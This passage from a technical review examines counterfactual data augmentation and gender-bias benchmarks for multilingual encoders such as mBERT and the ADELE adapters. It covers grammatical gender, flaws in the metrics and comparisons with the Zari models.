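CDA can even make non-binary language rarer in relative terms. Suppose "doctor" occurs 80 times with "he", 20 times with "she" and 10 times with singular "they". If only sentences with listed words get a gender-swapped copy, the counts become 100, 100 and 10, and the share of "they" falls from 9% to 5%. Also copying the other sentences unchanged, as Webster and colleagues did, keeps the share at 9%.

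A longer list could help. Webster and colleagues note that producing a sentence about "the person who pioneered the church" would require neutral terms as well as "man" and "woman". For race and religion, Xie and Lukasiewicz use a version of CDA with three groups instead of two, swapping each group's terms consistently within a passage. Adding "they" this way would be harder, because "He is a doctor" would become "They is a doctor". *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) added sentences with singular "they" to training data, but for grammar correction programs rather than general-purpose encoders.

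### Languages with grammatical gender

In English, swapping a few nouns and pronouns usually leaves a correct sentence. In many other languages, articles, adjectives or verbs have to agree with the noun. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, illustrate this with a Spanish sentence meaning "The German engineer is very skilled":

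- Original: *El ingeniero alemán es muy experto.*
- With only the noun swapped: *El ingeniera alemán es muy experto.*
- Correct: *La ingeniera alemana es muy experta.*

Four of the six words must change, but a list of noun pairs covers only one of them. Which words change also depends on the language. Spanish verbs don't mark gender, but Hebrew and Hindi verbs do. Vashishtha and colleagues needed separate masculine and feminine Hindi translations of a simple English template about what a person likes to do. They made their training text without Hindi word lists by swapping gender in English sentences and translating the results. ADELE avoids the problem by training only on English.

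Zmigrod and colleagues instead repaired the sentence around the swapped noun. Their program works in four steps:

1. Analyse the sentence, finding each word's dictionary form, its grammatical tags and the links between words.
2. Change the gender tag of a noun that refers to a person.
3. Work out which other tags must change.
4. Put each word into the form that its new tags require.

The third step uses a probability model over the gender tags $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ of the words. In simplified notation,

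$$\Pr(\tau) \propto \prod_{(i,j)} \phi_i(\tau_i)\,\psi_{ij}(\tau_i, \tau_j),$$

where the product runs over pairs of grammatically linked words. The factor $\psi_{ij}$ is large when two words that ought to agree do agree, as an adjective and its noun should. The factor $\phi_i$ favours each word's original tag, so the program changes no more than it has to. It learns the agreement patterns from ordinary sentences with grammatical annotations, and needs no examples of swapped pairs.

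The program produced the right form for 90% of words in 136 hand-checked Spanish sentences and 87% in 111 Hebrew sentences. Those figures include the many words that needed no change. It found only about 74% of the tags that should have changed in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. Nouns joined by "and" were one weak point. In *él es un ingeniero y escritor* ("he is an engineer and a writer"), the program could make *ingeniero* feminine and leave *escritor* masculine, because it had no way to detect that both nouns referred to the same person.

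Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models on Wikipedia text in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian. These predicted text from left to right and had no adapters. For one set of phrases about a good engineer, the Spanish models gave these log-probabilities, where a number closer to zero means a more likely phrase:

| Phrase | Original text | Plain swapping | Re-inflected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
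| *El ingeniero bueno* | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| *La ingeniera buena* | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
| *El ingeniera bueno* (ungrammatical) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |

With re-inflected sentences, the gap between the masculine and feminine phrases shrank from 3.7 to 2.0. Plain swapping left it at 3.8 and made the ungrammatical *el ingeniera* more likely than either correct phrase. (The paper reports a gap of 6.2 for plain swapping, which doesn't match its own log-probabilities.) Across the four languages, re-inflection reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Plain swapping also reduced stereotyping in some of the languages, despite its bad grammar. But it is a poor choice for a multilingual encoder because it can make incorrect phrases more likely than correct ones.

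### Rewriting swapped sentences with a language model

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, argue that plain CDA produces oversimplified sentences unlike those in pretraining, and that training on them damages a model's language ability. Their newer method, Context-CDA, swaps the gendered words as usual, then prompts a large language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to rephrase each sentence with more context.

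The rewritten text can be too complex or noisy for a small model to learn from, so a filter removes the 30% of sentences with the highest semantic entropy. To calculate a sentence's entropy, a program samples several rephrasings of it and groups those that mean the same thing. It then adds the probabilities within each group. The entropy is high when the probability is spread over many meanings, which suggests that the sentence is ambiguous or hard to interpret.

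Parihar and colleagues compared the two methods on five models, using news commentary as the debiasing text. Their figures for BERT and GPT-2, a model that generates text, were:

| Model and training | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no debiasing | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
| BERT, plain CDA | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
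| GPT-2, no debiasing | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, plain CDA | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

The two bias columns show the percentage of cases in which the model ranked a stereotyped sentence above a less stereotyped one, so 50 is ideal. The language score shows how often it ranked a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one. Context-CDA's main advantage is that it lowered BERT's language score by only about one point, compared with 11 for plain CDA. It reduced BERT's bias by only 0.8 and 1.5 points more than plain CDA did, and plain CDA did slightly better for GPT-2 on CrowS-Pairs.

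Context-CDA still swaps between two genders, and Parihar and colleagues leave multilingual tests to future work. The rewriting model could also introduce stereotypes, which the filter wouldn't catch because it measures uncertainty, not bias. It's also unclear whether ADELE would gain much from the method. Xie and Lukasiewicz trained adapters for BERT on Wikipedia text with simple gender swaps and found no drop in the language score, so the damage that Context-CDA repairs may matter much less when the original weights stay frozen.

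## How gender bias is measured across languages

Researchers have not settled on one test of gender bias in an encoder. Lauscher and colleagues used five tests to evaluate ADELE, and later studies of mBERT added others. Intrinsic measures are based on a model's word predictions or vectors, while extrinsic measures are based on its performance on a task after fine-tuning. Most of these tests were first developed for English, and some give misleading results in languages with grammatical gender.

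### BEC-Pro

BEC-Pro, the Bias Evaluation Corpus with Professions, tests how much a profession changes the probability of a gendered word. Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, chose 60 professions from US labour statistics. Women held at least 88% of the jobs in 20 of them, at most 3.3% in another 20, and about half in the rest. Five templates, such as "[person] works as a [profession]", combine each profession with 18 words or phrases for people. This gives 2,700 pairs of male and female sentences in each of English and German.

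The score comes from Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. The association between a gendered word $t$ and a profession $p$ is

$$a_{t,p} = \log \frac{P(t \mid \text{profession visible})}{P(t \mid \text{profession masked})}.$$

Both probabilities are for $t$ at a masked position. The bias of a pair is the difference between its male word $m$ and its female word $f$:

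$$b = a_{m,p} - a_{f,p}.$$

A value of 0 means no bias, and a positive value means that the profession favours the male word. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Sentence | Word | Profession visible | Profession masked | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ___ is a mechanic | he | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| ___ is a mechanic | she | 0.05 | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| ___ is a nurse | he | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.39 |
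| ___ is a nurse | she | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 |

The bias is about 1.8 for "mechanic" and −2.5 for "nurse".

Dividing by the second probability isolates the effect of the profession by removing the model's general tendency to predict "he" more often than "she". The score therefore does not measure that tendency. For example, if "engineer" raised the probability of "he" from 0.40 to 0.44 and of "she" from 0.20 to 0.22, the score would be 0, even though "he" would still be twice as likely as "she".

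Lauscher and colleagues report the average of $b$ over all pairs and the share of pairs in which $b$ is below a threshold of 0.1 or 0.7.

### DisCo

DisCo (Discovery of Correlations) is Webster and colleagues' sentence-completion test. A typical pair is "John studied ___ at college" and "Veronica studied ___ at college". Webster and colleagues looked at the model's top three predictions for each blank. Lauscher and colleagues instead keep every word with a probability above 0.1, which gives a set $C_m$ for the male name and $C_f$ for the female one. Their first score is the average overlap between the sets over $N$ tests:

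$$\text{frac} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \frac{|C_m \cap C_f|}{\min(|C_m|, |C_f|)}.$$

The second is the average difference in probability, relative to the total probability of the predicted words:

$$\text{diff} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \frac{\sum_{t \in C_m \cup C_f} |p_m(t) - p_f(t)|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sum_{t \in C_m} p_m(t) + \sum_{t \in C_f} p_f(t)\right)}.$$

(The paper prints $C_m$ in both sums of the denominator, presumably by mistake.) An unbiased model has an overlap of 1 and a difference of 0.

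Suppose the model predicts law with probability 0.30 and medicine with 0.20 after "John", and law with 0.20 and art with 0.25 after "Veronica". The sets share one word out of two, so the overlap is 0.5. If medicine has a probability of 0.05 after "Veronica" and art has 0.05 after "John", the differences for law, medicine and art add up to 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.45. Dividing by 0.475, the average of the two sets' total probabilities, gives about 0.95.

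ADELE's test used 92 pairs drawn from the most popular US baby names of 2019, matched by rank, so Liam goes with Olivia. A name can suggest a person's age or background as well as gender, so not every difference in results between Liam and Olivia is due to gender.

Vashishtha and colleagues extended DisCo to six Indian languages: Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Tamil, Gujarati and Marathi. They translated Webster and colleagues' 14 templates by machine, had native speakers correct them, and used Indian names. Their score is the fraction of blanks whose predictions differ significantly between genders, according to a chi-squared test. A score of 0 means no bias and 1 means complete bias, the reverse of the overlap score in ADELE. Hindi verbs also mark gender, so part of any difference may come from the verb rather than the name.

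### WEAT and XWEAT

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses vectors rather than predictions. Caliskan and colleagues created it in 2017 for word embeddings. ADELE's version, WEAT 7, takes a set $A$ of male words, a set $B$ of female words, a set $X$ of science and maths words, and a set $Y$ of art words. For each gendered word $t$, it computes

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\cos(t,x) - \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\cos(t,y),$$

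where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The effect size is

$$e = \frac{\text{mean}_{t \in A}\, s(t) - \text{mean}_{t \in B}\, s(t)}{\text{standard deviation of } s(t) \text{ over } A \cup B}.$$

An effect size of 0 means no bias, and a positive one means that male words are closer to science and female words closer to art. For sets of equal size, the effect size ranges from −2 to 2. A permutation test, which reshuffles the gendered words between the two sets, checks whether the result could be due to chance.

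XWEAT, by Lauscher and Glavaš, translates some of these tests into German, Spanish, Italian, Croatian, Russian and Turkish.

An encoder has no fixed vector for a word, so Lauscher and colleagues fed each word in alone and averaged its vectors over several layers. The choice of layers can change the sign of the effect size. For mBERT before any debiasing, the Croatian effect size was −0.57 when the average included the model's input vectors and 1.08 when it left them out. The Italian effect size was 1.02 with the input vectors and −0.55 without them.

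WEAT may also miss bias that appears in a model's predictions. Kurita and colleagues ran five WEAT tests on English BERT, three of them about gender, and found no significant bias at the 1% level. Using their own log-probability score, they found significant bias in all five.

### Bias-STS-B and Bias-NLI

These two extrinsic tests first require fine-tuning the encoder for a task. For Bias-STS-B, the task is to rate how similar two sentences are. The model compares "A nurse is walking" with "A man is walking" and then with "A woman is walking". The bias score is the average absolute difference between the two ratings over 16,980 such cases, so 0 means no bias. Ratings of 2.1 and 2.9, for example, contribute 0.8.

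Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, in which case the correct answer is "neutral". Bias-NLI uses pairs in which neutral is always correct. "A woman bought a car" says nothing about whether a physician bought one. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) defines two scores over $M$ pairs, where $e_i$, $n_i$ and $c_i$ are the probabilities of implication, neutral and contradiction:

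$$\text{net neutral} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i, \qquad \text{fraction neutral} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[n_i = \max(e_i, n_i, c_i)\right].$$

Net neutral is the average probability the model assigns to "neutral", the correct answer, and fraction neutral is the share of sentence pairs for which "neutral" is the model's top answer. Both are 1 for an unbiased model. Suppose that three pairs have neutral probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and that "neutral" is the top answer for the first two. Net neutral is then 0.53 and fraction neutral is 0.67.

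ADELE's version has 1,936,512 pairs, but Lauscher and colleagues found that net neutral scores still varied widely when they repeated the fine-tuning. They suggested that the measure may not be robust.

Neither formula compares the genders, which is a more basic problem. A model that predicts that "A physician bought a car" contradicts both "A woman bought a car" and "A man bought a car" treats men and women alike, but both predictions lower its score. English BERT labeled only 1% of the pairs neutral, so many of its mistakes may have nothing to do with gender. A rise in these scores is good evidence that a model makes fewer unjustified inferences, but weaker evidence that it has less gender bias.

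### CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet

CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of English sentences about groups that have faced discrimination in the United States. Like StereoSet, it measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped sentence, and a score of 50% is neutral.

Each StereoSet item also has an unrelated option, which supplies the language score. If that score is low, the stereotype score means little. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, uses a graded version of the score,

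$$SS = \frac{e^{\ell(s^+)}}{e^{\ell(s^+)} + e^{\ell(s^-)}},$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the stereotyped ($s^+$) or counter-stereotyped ($s^-$) text. It is 0.5 when the model rates both equally. The percentage score, by contrast, treats a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike.

StereoSet's labels are also easy to misread, because 0 marks the *anti*-stereotype in the Hugging Face version. Kumar showed that reversing the labels, along with a similar error in another benchmark, made a set of models look slightly anti-stereotypical in English, and the software gave no warning.

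### Multilingual Bias Evaluation

Kaneko and colleagues introduced Multilingual Bias Evaluation (MBE) in 2022 to avoid writing a new test for every language. It uses parallel text, in this case TED talks with translations. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?*, set out the procedure:

1. Find the English sentences that contain male or female words.
2. Collect their translations into a male set $T_m$ and a female set $T_f$.
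3. Score the likelihood of each translated sentence, $A(S)$, by averaging the log-probabilities of its words and giving more weight to those that receive more of the model's attention.
4. Compare every male sentence with every female one.

The result is

$$\text{MBE} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{S_m \in T_m}\sum_{S_f \in T_f} \gamma(S_m, S_f)\, \mathbf{1}\left[A(S_m) > A(S_f)\right]}{\sum_{S_m \in T_m}\sum_{S_f \in T_f} \gamma(S_m, S_f)},$$

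where $\gamma$ is the similarity between the two sentences. It is the weighted percentage of comparisons that the male sentence wins, so 50 is neutral. If a female sentence loses to a male sentence with similarity 0.9 and beats one with similarity 0.3, the score is 0.9 / 1.2, or 75.

MBE measures only whether sentences with male words are more likely overall, so it doesn't test any particular stereotype. It also compares sentences that may differ in many ways besides gender, and the similarity weights only partly correct for this.

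Yu and colleagues found that the scores depend heavily on the sample. The original study used about a quarter of the available sentences, and its scores for German, Portuguese, Chinese and Spanish models were all above 50. With all the sentences included, the four scores fell below 50. The German score went from 54.7 to 45.8.

Yu and colleagues then compared only pairs of sentences that differed in their gendered words. They made the pairs in two ways, from a word list and from a model's predictions. The two methods disagreed about the direction of bias in English, Chinese and Spanish. A score a few points from 50 is therefore weak evidence of which gender a model favours.

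MBE also assumes that a translation keeps the gendered words of the English sentence. Yu and colleagues searched translations of gendered English sentences for words from their translated list, and found them in 92% of the German sentences but only 37% of the Japanese and 19% of the Arabic ones. Japanese speakers often drop pronouns, and a simple list misses many of the forms that Arabic words take.

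### Grammatical gender

Bartl and colleagues designed BEC-Pro for English and German, but concluded that it doesn't work in German. The table gives the average associations for an English and a German BERT model:

| Professions | English: male words | English: female words | German: male words | German: female words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | −0.68 | 0.50 | 1.34 | 2.05 |
| Balanced | 0.05 | −0.35 | 1.36 | 2.14 |
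| Mostly men | 0.16 | −0.83 | 1.46 | 2.14 |

In English, the associations follow the make-up of the workforce. In German, they hardly change from one group of professions to another.

This happens because German job titles reveal the person's gender. The ending *-in* in *Mechanikerin* (female mechanic) makes the model more likely to predict a female word in the blank, while *Mechaniker* (male mechanic) makes a male word more likely. Hiding the job title also removes this grammatical clue, so both associations come out strongly positive. Bartl and colleagues attribute the higher figures for female words to the feminine ending, which is more distinctive than the plain masculine form.

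Lauscher and colleagues nevertheless used the German version to test whether debiasing transferred from English. A lower German score alone cannot show whether an adapter weakened a stereotype or made mBERT less sensitive to the ending *-in*, which would damage the model's grammar.

Word-vector tests have a similar problem. Nouns of the same grammatical gender occur with the same articles and adjective endings, which pulls their vectors together. In German, *Mathematik* and *Algebra* are feminine, while *Tanz* (dance) and *Roman* (novel) are masculine. Grammar may therefore pull male words towards some art terms in XWEAT, against the stereotype the test measures. Of the six XWEAT languages, only Turkish has no grammatical gender.

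Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to separate grammatical gender from social gender in several encoders, including mBERT. They put about 6,000 inanimate nouns from each of Spanish and French in neutral sentences, and used the difference between the average masculine and average feminine vectors as a direction for grammatical gender. Removing this direction from mBERT's vectors eliminated 97–98% of the gender gap between inanimate nouns, and about 22% of the gap between masculine and feminine job titles in Spanish and 23% in French. Some of what looks like social gender therefore overlaps with grammatical gender, but most of the gap between job titles remains.

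Sentence tests could avoid the problem by hiding every grammatical clue to gender. In *From Language to Country to Valence*, Sun (2026) uses two linked blanks, as in "___ trabaja como ___" ("___ works as ___"). The choices are *Él* with *ingeniero* and *Ella* with *ingeniera*. Both completions are grammatical, and neither word reveals the other's gender because both are hidden.

### Overcorrection

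Overcorrection is debiasing that pushes a bias past neutral into the opposite direction. Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) call this overcompensation in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* and found several cases in mBERT. They note that it is especially likely when a model's score is close to neutral before debiasing.

A measure can reveal overcorrection only if it shows the direction of the bias. WEAT scores are signed, and they showed that ADELE had reversed a mild bias in English BERT, from 0.79 to −0.98. CrowS-Pairs and MBE also show direction if researchers report the raw percentage, but Vashishtha and colleagues report MBE as the distance from 50. On that scale, a model that goes from 60% to 40% appears unchanged, and one that goes from 60% to 45% appears to have halved its bias, although both now lean the other way.

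A model can have strong biases even if its raw score is exactly 50. It could choose, with near certainty, the stereotyped sentence in half of the pairs and the counter-stereotyped one in the other half. Averaging signed scores has the same weakness. In the worked example for BEC-Pro, the biases of 1.8 and −2.5 average to only about −0.3.

Thresholds can hide a reversal in bias. Lauscher and colleagues define a pair as passing if $b$ is below 0.7, so a pair with a bias of −2.5 passes.

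Judging from their published numbers, Lauscher and colleagues actually seem to have used absolute values. Bartl and colleagues' English averages give a signed bias of −1.18 for professions with mostly women, 0.40 for balanced ones and 0.99 for those with mostly men, and 0.07 overall. Lauscher and colleagues report an average of 1.33 for English BERT, with only 5% of pairs below 0.1. If they had kept the signs, most pairs with a typically female profession would have fallen below that threshold. With absolute values, a strong reversal of the stereotype does count as bias, but a reader can't tell whether any remaining bias is the original stereotype or its opposite.

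### Why a model that has learned nothing can look fair

A model that predicts at random has no stereotypes, because it has no knowledge of any kind. Many of these measures give it a perfect score:

| Measure | Value for no bias | Expected score without any learning |
|---|---|---|
| BEC-Pro | 0 | 0 |
| WEAT | 0 | about 0 |
| Bias-STS-B | 0 | 0 if it gives every pair the same rating |
| CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, MBE | 50% | about 50% |
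| Bias-NLI, net neutral | 1 | 0.33 if all three answers are equally likely |

On BEC-Pro, a model that gives every word the same probability appears unbiased. Its probabilities are the same whether or not the profession is masked, so their ratio is 1 and the logarithm of that ratio is 0. Bias-NLI penalises random answers, but a model that always answers "neutral" gets a perfect score.

Debiasing that damages a model can still improve its bias score, so researchers usually report a measure of the model's ability alongside that score. StereoSet includes an unrelated option for this purpose, and Lauscher and colleagues report accuracy on the ordinary versions of both extrinsic tasks. BEC-Pro, DisCo and WEAT have no such check built in.

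Bias scores are hard to compare across languages because a model knows some languages better than others. In *EuroGEST*, Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025) tested 24 text-generating models in 30 European languages and found stronger stereotyping in larger models, and generally in the languages a model officially supports. They reason that a better model picks up more of the patterns in its training text, including stereotypes. A low score for mBERT in a language with a small Wikipedia could therefore mean that the model knows little of the language.

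Scores that ignore the direction of bias can make random answers look biased. Sun asks a model each question ten times and measures how far its answers depart from an even split, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random answers score 0.246 on average, because ten random answers usually don't split evenly. Scores based on distance from 50% have the same problem. On a CrowS-Pairs sample of 40 pairs, the size that Reusens and colleagues used, random choices would land about 6 points from 50% on average, so small changes in this distance mean very little.

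### Flawed items and single comparisons

Blodgett and colleagues published a well-known criticism of stereotype benchmarks in 2021. Kumar cites it for the finding that many items do not clearly express a stereotype. Reusens and colleagues cite it for a flaw in CrowS-Pairs: the choice of names can strongly affect a model's predictions. If one sentence in a pair has a common name and the other a rare one, the model may rate the first as more likely for that reason alone.

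Even a well-written sentence pair can give a misleading measure of bias. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) compared "Boys are good at math" with "Girls are good at math" in Llama-3.1-8B, and made the same comparison for "bad at math". The model gave both phrases a higher probability after "Girls", with differences in average log-probability of −0.33 for "good at math" and −0.48 for "bad at math". The first result alone would suggest that the model associates maths ability with girls, but the second suggests the opposite. Across several models and four languages, 17–30% of stereotypes produced a contradiction of this kind.

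Their remedy is to subtract the second difference from the first:

$$-0.33 - (-0.48) = 0.15.$$

The positive result means that "good at math" is more strongly associated with boys than "bad at math" is. This comparison adjusts for a general preference for one group's words. BEC-Pro adjusts for it by dividing by the probability without the profession. CrowS-Pairs and MBE make no such adjustment, so the preference can be counted as a stereotype.

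### What translation changes

CrowS-Pairs reflects American stereotypes, and translating it doesn't add those of other countries. Reusens and colleagues acknowledge that their French, German and Dutch versions do not adequately represent local stereotypes. A model could do well on the German version and still reproduce local prejudices that the test doesn't cover.

Translation can also erase the difference between the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions of a test sentence. Kumar machine-translated 362 English test items into seven languages. In 37 of the 2,534 translations, the two versions became identical, mostly because the target language doesn't mark gender on the pronoun. In other translations, the name Ebony became the word for the wood.

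The ten text-generating models in Kumar's study all had lower average stereotype scores in the other languages than in English. But the scores for individual items don't suggest less bias, since they were about as far from neutral as in English in nearly every language. They were also consistent within a language, since scores for reworded Hindi items correlated at 0.84 with the originals. Scores for English items correlated at only 0.23 with those for their translations, compared with 0.48 for their English rewordings. The models may have had different associations in each language, which partly cancelled out in the average.

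Bad translations explain only a small part of the low correlation. When Kumar kept only the 69% of translations that a language model judged fully faithful, the correlation rose to just 0.27. The models were much larger than mBERT, but on any translated test, a lower average than in English doesn't show that a model is fairer.

### Newer multilingual benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 cover many more languages, but most of them still involve translation. SHADES (2025) has 728 short statements in 16 languages. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reports that the SHADES annotations show whether people in each of 37 regions would recognise a statement as a stereotype, which helps researchers avoid testing a model on a stereotype that nobody in a region holds. *StereoTales* (2026) has models write stories in 10 languages, from prompts that native speakers translated, and looks for stereotypes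 in the stories instead of starting from a list. This method suits chatbots but not encoders such as mBERT.

EuroGEST has the widest coverage, with about 71,000 sentences on 16 gender stereotypes in 30 European languages. It translates 3,565 English sentences by machine and filters the results. Professional translators rated a sample at 90.8 out of 100 on average and agreed with 95.9% of the gender labels. Rowe and colleagues warn that the stereotypes may still reflect English-speaking countries more than others.

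What EuroGEST improves is the treatment of grammar. For each sentence, it compares a masculine and a feminine version, such as *Som emotívny* and *Som emotívna*, Slovak for "I am emotional". The score is the relative likelihood of the masculine version,

$$r = \frac{e^{\ell_m}}{e^{\ell_m} + e^{\ell_f}},$$

where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_f$ are the average log-probabilities per token. (The paper's formula has the two the wrong way round.) Models often favour masculine forms in general because these are more common, so a value above 0.5 doesn't prove stereotyping. EuroGEST therefore averages $r$ over sentences with stereotypes about men ($q_m$) and about women ($q_f$), and takes the ratio $q_m / q_f$. If these averages are 0.66 and 0.60, the ratio is 1.1. A ratio of 1 means no stereotyping, even if the model favours masculine forms everywhere.

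Xiao and Li object that EuroGEST still treats grammatical gender as social gender. This objection is weaker against EuroGEST than against word-vector tests, because the feminine ending in *Som emotívna* shows that the speaker is a woman, while the feminine gender of *Mathematik* doesn't indicate any person's gender.

Sun's benchmark uses native text. It contains 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German, a third of them about gender. Sun translated only the search terms, and native speakers labelled the posts. Native posts are more realistic than translated ones, but they aren't about the same things in each language. For gender, the average score was 0.247 in English and 0.310 in Spanish. The gap between two English-speaking countries was larger, with posts from Australian communities scoring 0.294 and those from Canadian ones 0.200. The score also doesn't show the direction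 of bias, so it couldn't detect overcorrection.

A 2025 survey cited in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that bias tests still concentrate on a few languages and that experiments on reducing bias in several languages are comparatively scarce.

### Do intrinsic scores predict bias in tasks?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded in 2021 that intrinsic scores do not reliably predict bias in tasks. Kurita and colleagues had earlier found a weak link. They trained a classifier on BERT's vectors to identify the person a pronoun refers to. It was somewhat more likely to link "she" to nobody in the text when the topic was male-associated on their log-probability score. They call this tendency and the score highly correlated, but the rank correlation was only 0.207. With thousands of examples, a correlation of that size is statistically significant,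 but it leaves nearly all of the variation unexplained.

Rowe and colleagues accept that intrinsic scores can't predict discrimination in a particular use. They defend the scores as a way to find strong associations that deserve a closer look, and say they are far easier to extend to many languages than task-based tests. This is a reasonable case for using intrinsic scores to screen models, but not for treating a lower score as proof that a system will be fairer. Both of ADELE's extrinsic tests were in English, so the evidence that its debiasing carries over to other languages comes entirely from German BEC-Pro and XWEAT, the two tests most exposed to grammatical gender.

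## Adapters compared with retraining the whole model

The clearest evidence on whether adapters can match retraining comes from English, where grammatical gender doesn't distort the tests and several groups have debiased the same models in different ways. In 2021, Lauscher and colleagues designed ADELE to reduce bias as well as the best existing methods, be much more efficient to train, and preserve everything the model learned in pretraining. Later experiments on gender bias in BERT suggest that it met the first goal. However, the efficiency gains over full fine-tuning were modest, and BERT lost some factual knowledge with adapters in place, even though its own weights were frozen.

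### ADELE and the Zari models

Lauscher and colleagues compared ADELE with the unmodified English BERT and with the two Zari models, which Webster and colleagues had released in 2020. Webster and colleagues retrained one from scratch on gender-swapped text for a million steps. They made the other without a list of gendered words, by training the public BERT for another 100,000 steps on ordinary Wikipedia text with more dropout. Dropout sets a random share of a model's internal values to zero at each training step, usually to stop the model from memorising its training examples. Webster and colleagues raised this share from 10% to 15% for attention weights and to 20% for hidden values, reasoning that dropout interrupts the associations that attention builds between words.

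| Measure (value for no bias) | BERT | Zari, swapped text | Zari, more dropout | ADELE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEC-Pro, average bias (0) | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| BEC-Pro, pairs below 0.7 (100%) | 37% | 45% | 38% | 85% |
| DisCo, overlap (1) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| DisCo, difference (0) | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| WEAT 7, effect size (0) | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.98 |
| Bias-STS-B, difference (0) | 0.313 | 0.087 | 0.118 | 0.121 |
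| Bias-NLI, fraction neutral (1) | 0.010 | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.127 |
| Bias-NLI, net neutral (1) | 0.082 | 0.163 | 0.115 | 0.173 |

ADELE's best result was on BEC-Pro. The score is a logarithm, so an average of 1.33 means revealing the profession typically changes the odds of a male word against a female one by a factor of about 3.8. The factor was 1.5 with ADELE and 3.0 and 3.3 with the two Zari models.

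Both Zari models did worse than ordinary BERT on DisCo. The dropout model had done better than BERT in the original study, where extra dropout cut the number of gendered completions for first names from 3.4 to 0.7. However, the two studies scored DisCo differently. Webster and colleagues, who ran the original study, looked for differences across a whole list of names, while Lauscher and colleagues compared the names in pairs. A model whose predictions vary erratically from name to name can score well on the first test and badly on the second. ADELE's good DisCo score therefore shows that its predictions depend less on the name, and gender may account for only part of that reduction.

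The results on the extrinsic tests were closer. On Bias-STS-B, the Zari model trained on swapped text did best, with 0.087 against ADELE's 0.121, and the dropout model was about level with ADELE. ADELE had the highest scores on Bias-NLI, but the differences are small for a measure that varies so much between runs, and none of the models did well. ADELE raised the share of pairs labelled neutral from 0.010 to only 0.127, so it still mislabelled 87% of them. Its net neutral score of 0.173 is about half the score of a model that gives all three answers equal probability.

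On WEAT, ADELE overcorrected. It changed BERT's effect size from 0.79, which was not statistically significant, to −0.98, which was significant in the opposite direction. The result depended on which layers supplied the word vectors. In unmodified BERT, the upper layers gave nearly neutral vectors. With ADELE, the upper layers showed the reversed bias, and the lowest layers gave the most neutral vectors. This fits the way adapters work, since each layer's correction adds to those of the layers below.

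ADELE had little effect on BERT's performance on ordinary tasks. Accuracy on natural language inference fell from 84.77% to 84.13%, and the correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 88.78 to 88.93. The Zari models were slightly more accurate at inference, with 85.52% and 86.06%, but they are three times as large.

### Comparing models of the same size

The difference in size makes the comparison hard to interpret. Both Zari models are versions of BERT Large, which has 24 layers and 336 million weights, while ADELE adds its adapters to BERT Base, which has 12 layers and 110 million weights. Lauscher and colleagues report no results for an unmodified BERT Large, so a BEC-Pro score of 1.11 could be a big improvement on that model or no improvement at all.

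Webster and colleagues had tested both sizes before debiasing, using other measures, and found no consistent relationship between size and gendered correlations. Their similarity test measured whether a profession's similarity to "woman" rather than "man" followed the share of women in that profession. The correlation was 0.59 for BERT Base and 0.56 for BERT Large. Retraining on swapped text cut the correlation for BERT Large to 0.06, and dropout cut it to 0.43. The Zari model's good score on Bias-STS-B therefore probably reflects debiasing rather than a better starting point, but there is no such check for BEC-Pro.

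Chance may also play a part, because retraining from scratch begins with new random weights, so the new model can differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the text. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a set of BERT models pretrained from different random starting points, offers a way to separate the effect of chance from the effect of the text. Its experiment on CDA compares 50,000 extra training steps on swapped text with training from scratch on the same text, across many pretraining runs. The 2021 comparison of ADELE and Zari had only one pretrained model of each kind.

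Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, removed the difference in size by training ADELE's adapters on BERT Large, using a tenth of Wikipedia. They evaluated the models on revised versions of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, each with about 200 sentence pairs that differ only in their gendered words. The two benchmarks still ranked the models differently by bias, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The correlation rose to 0.67 when four kinds of stereotype were weighted equally: personality traits, attitudes, roles and physical characteristics. The scores below use this weighting, and a score of 50 is neutral.

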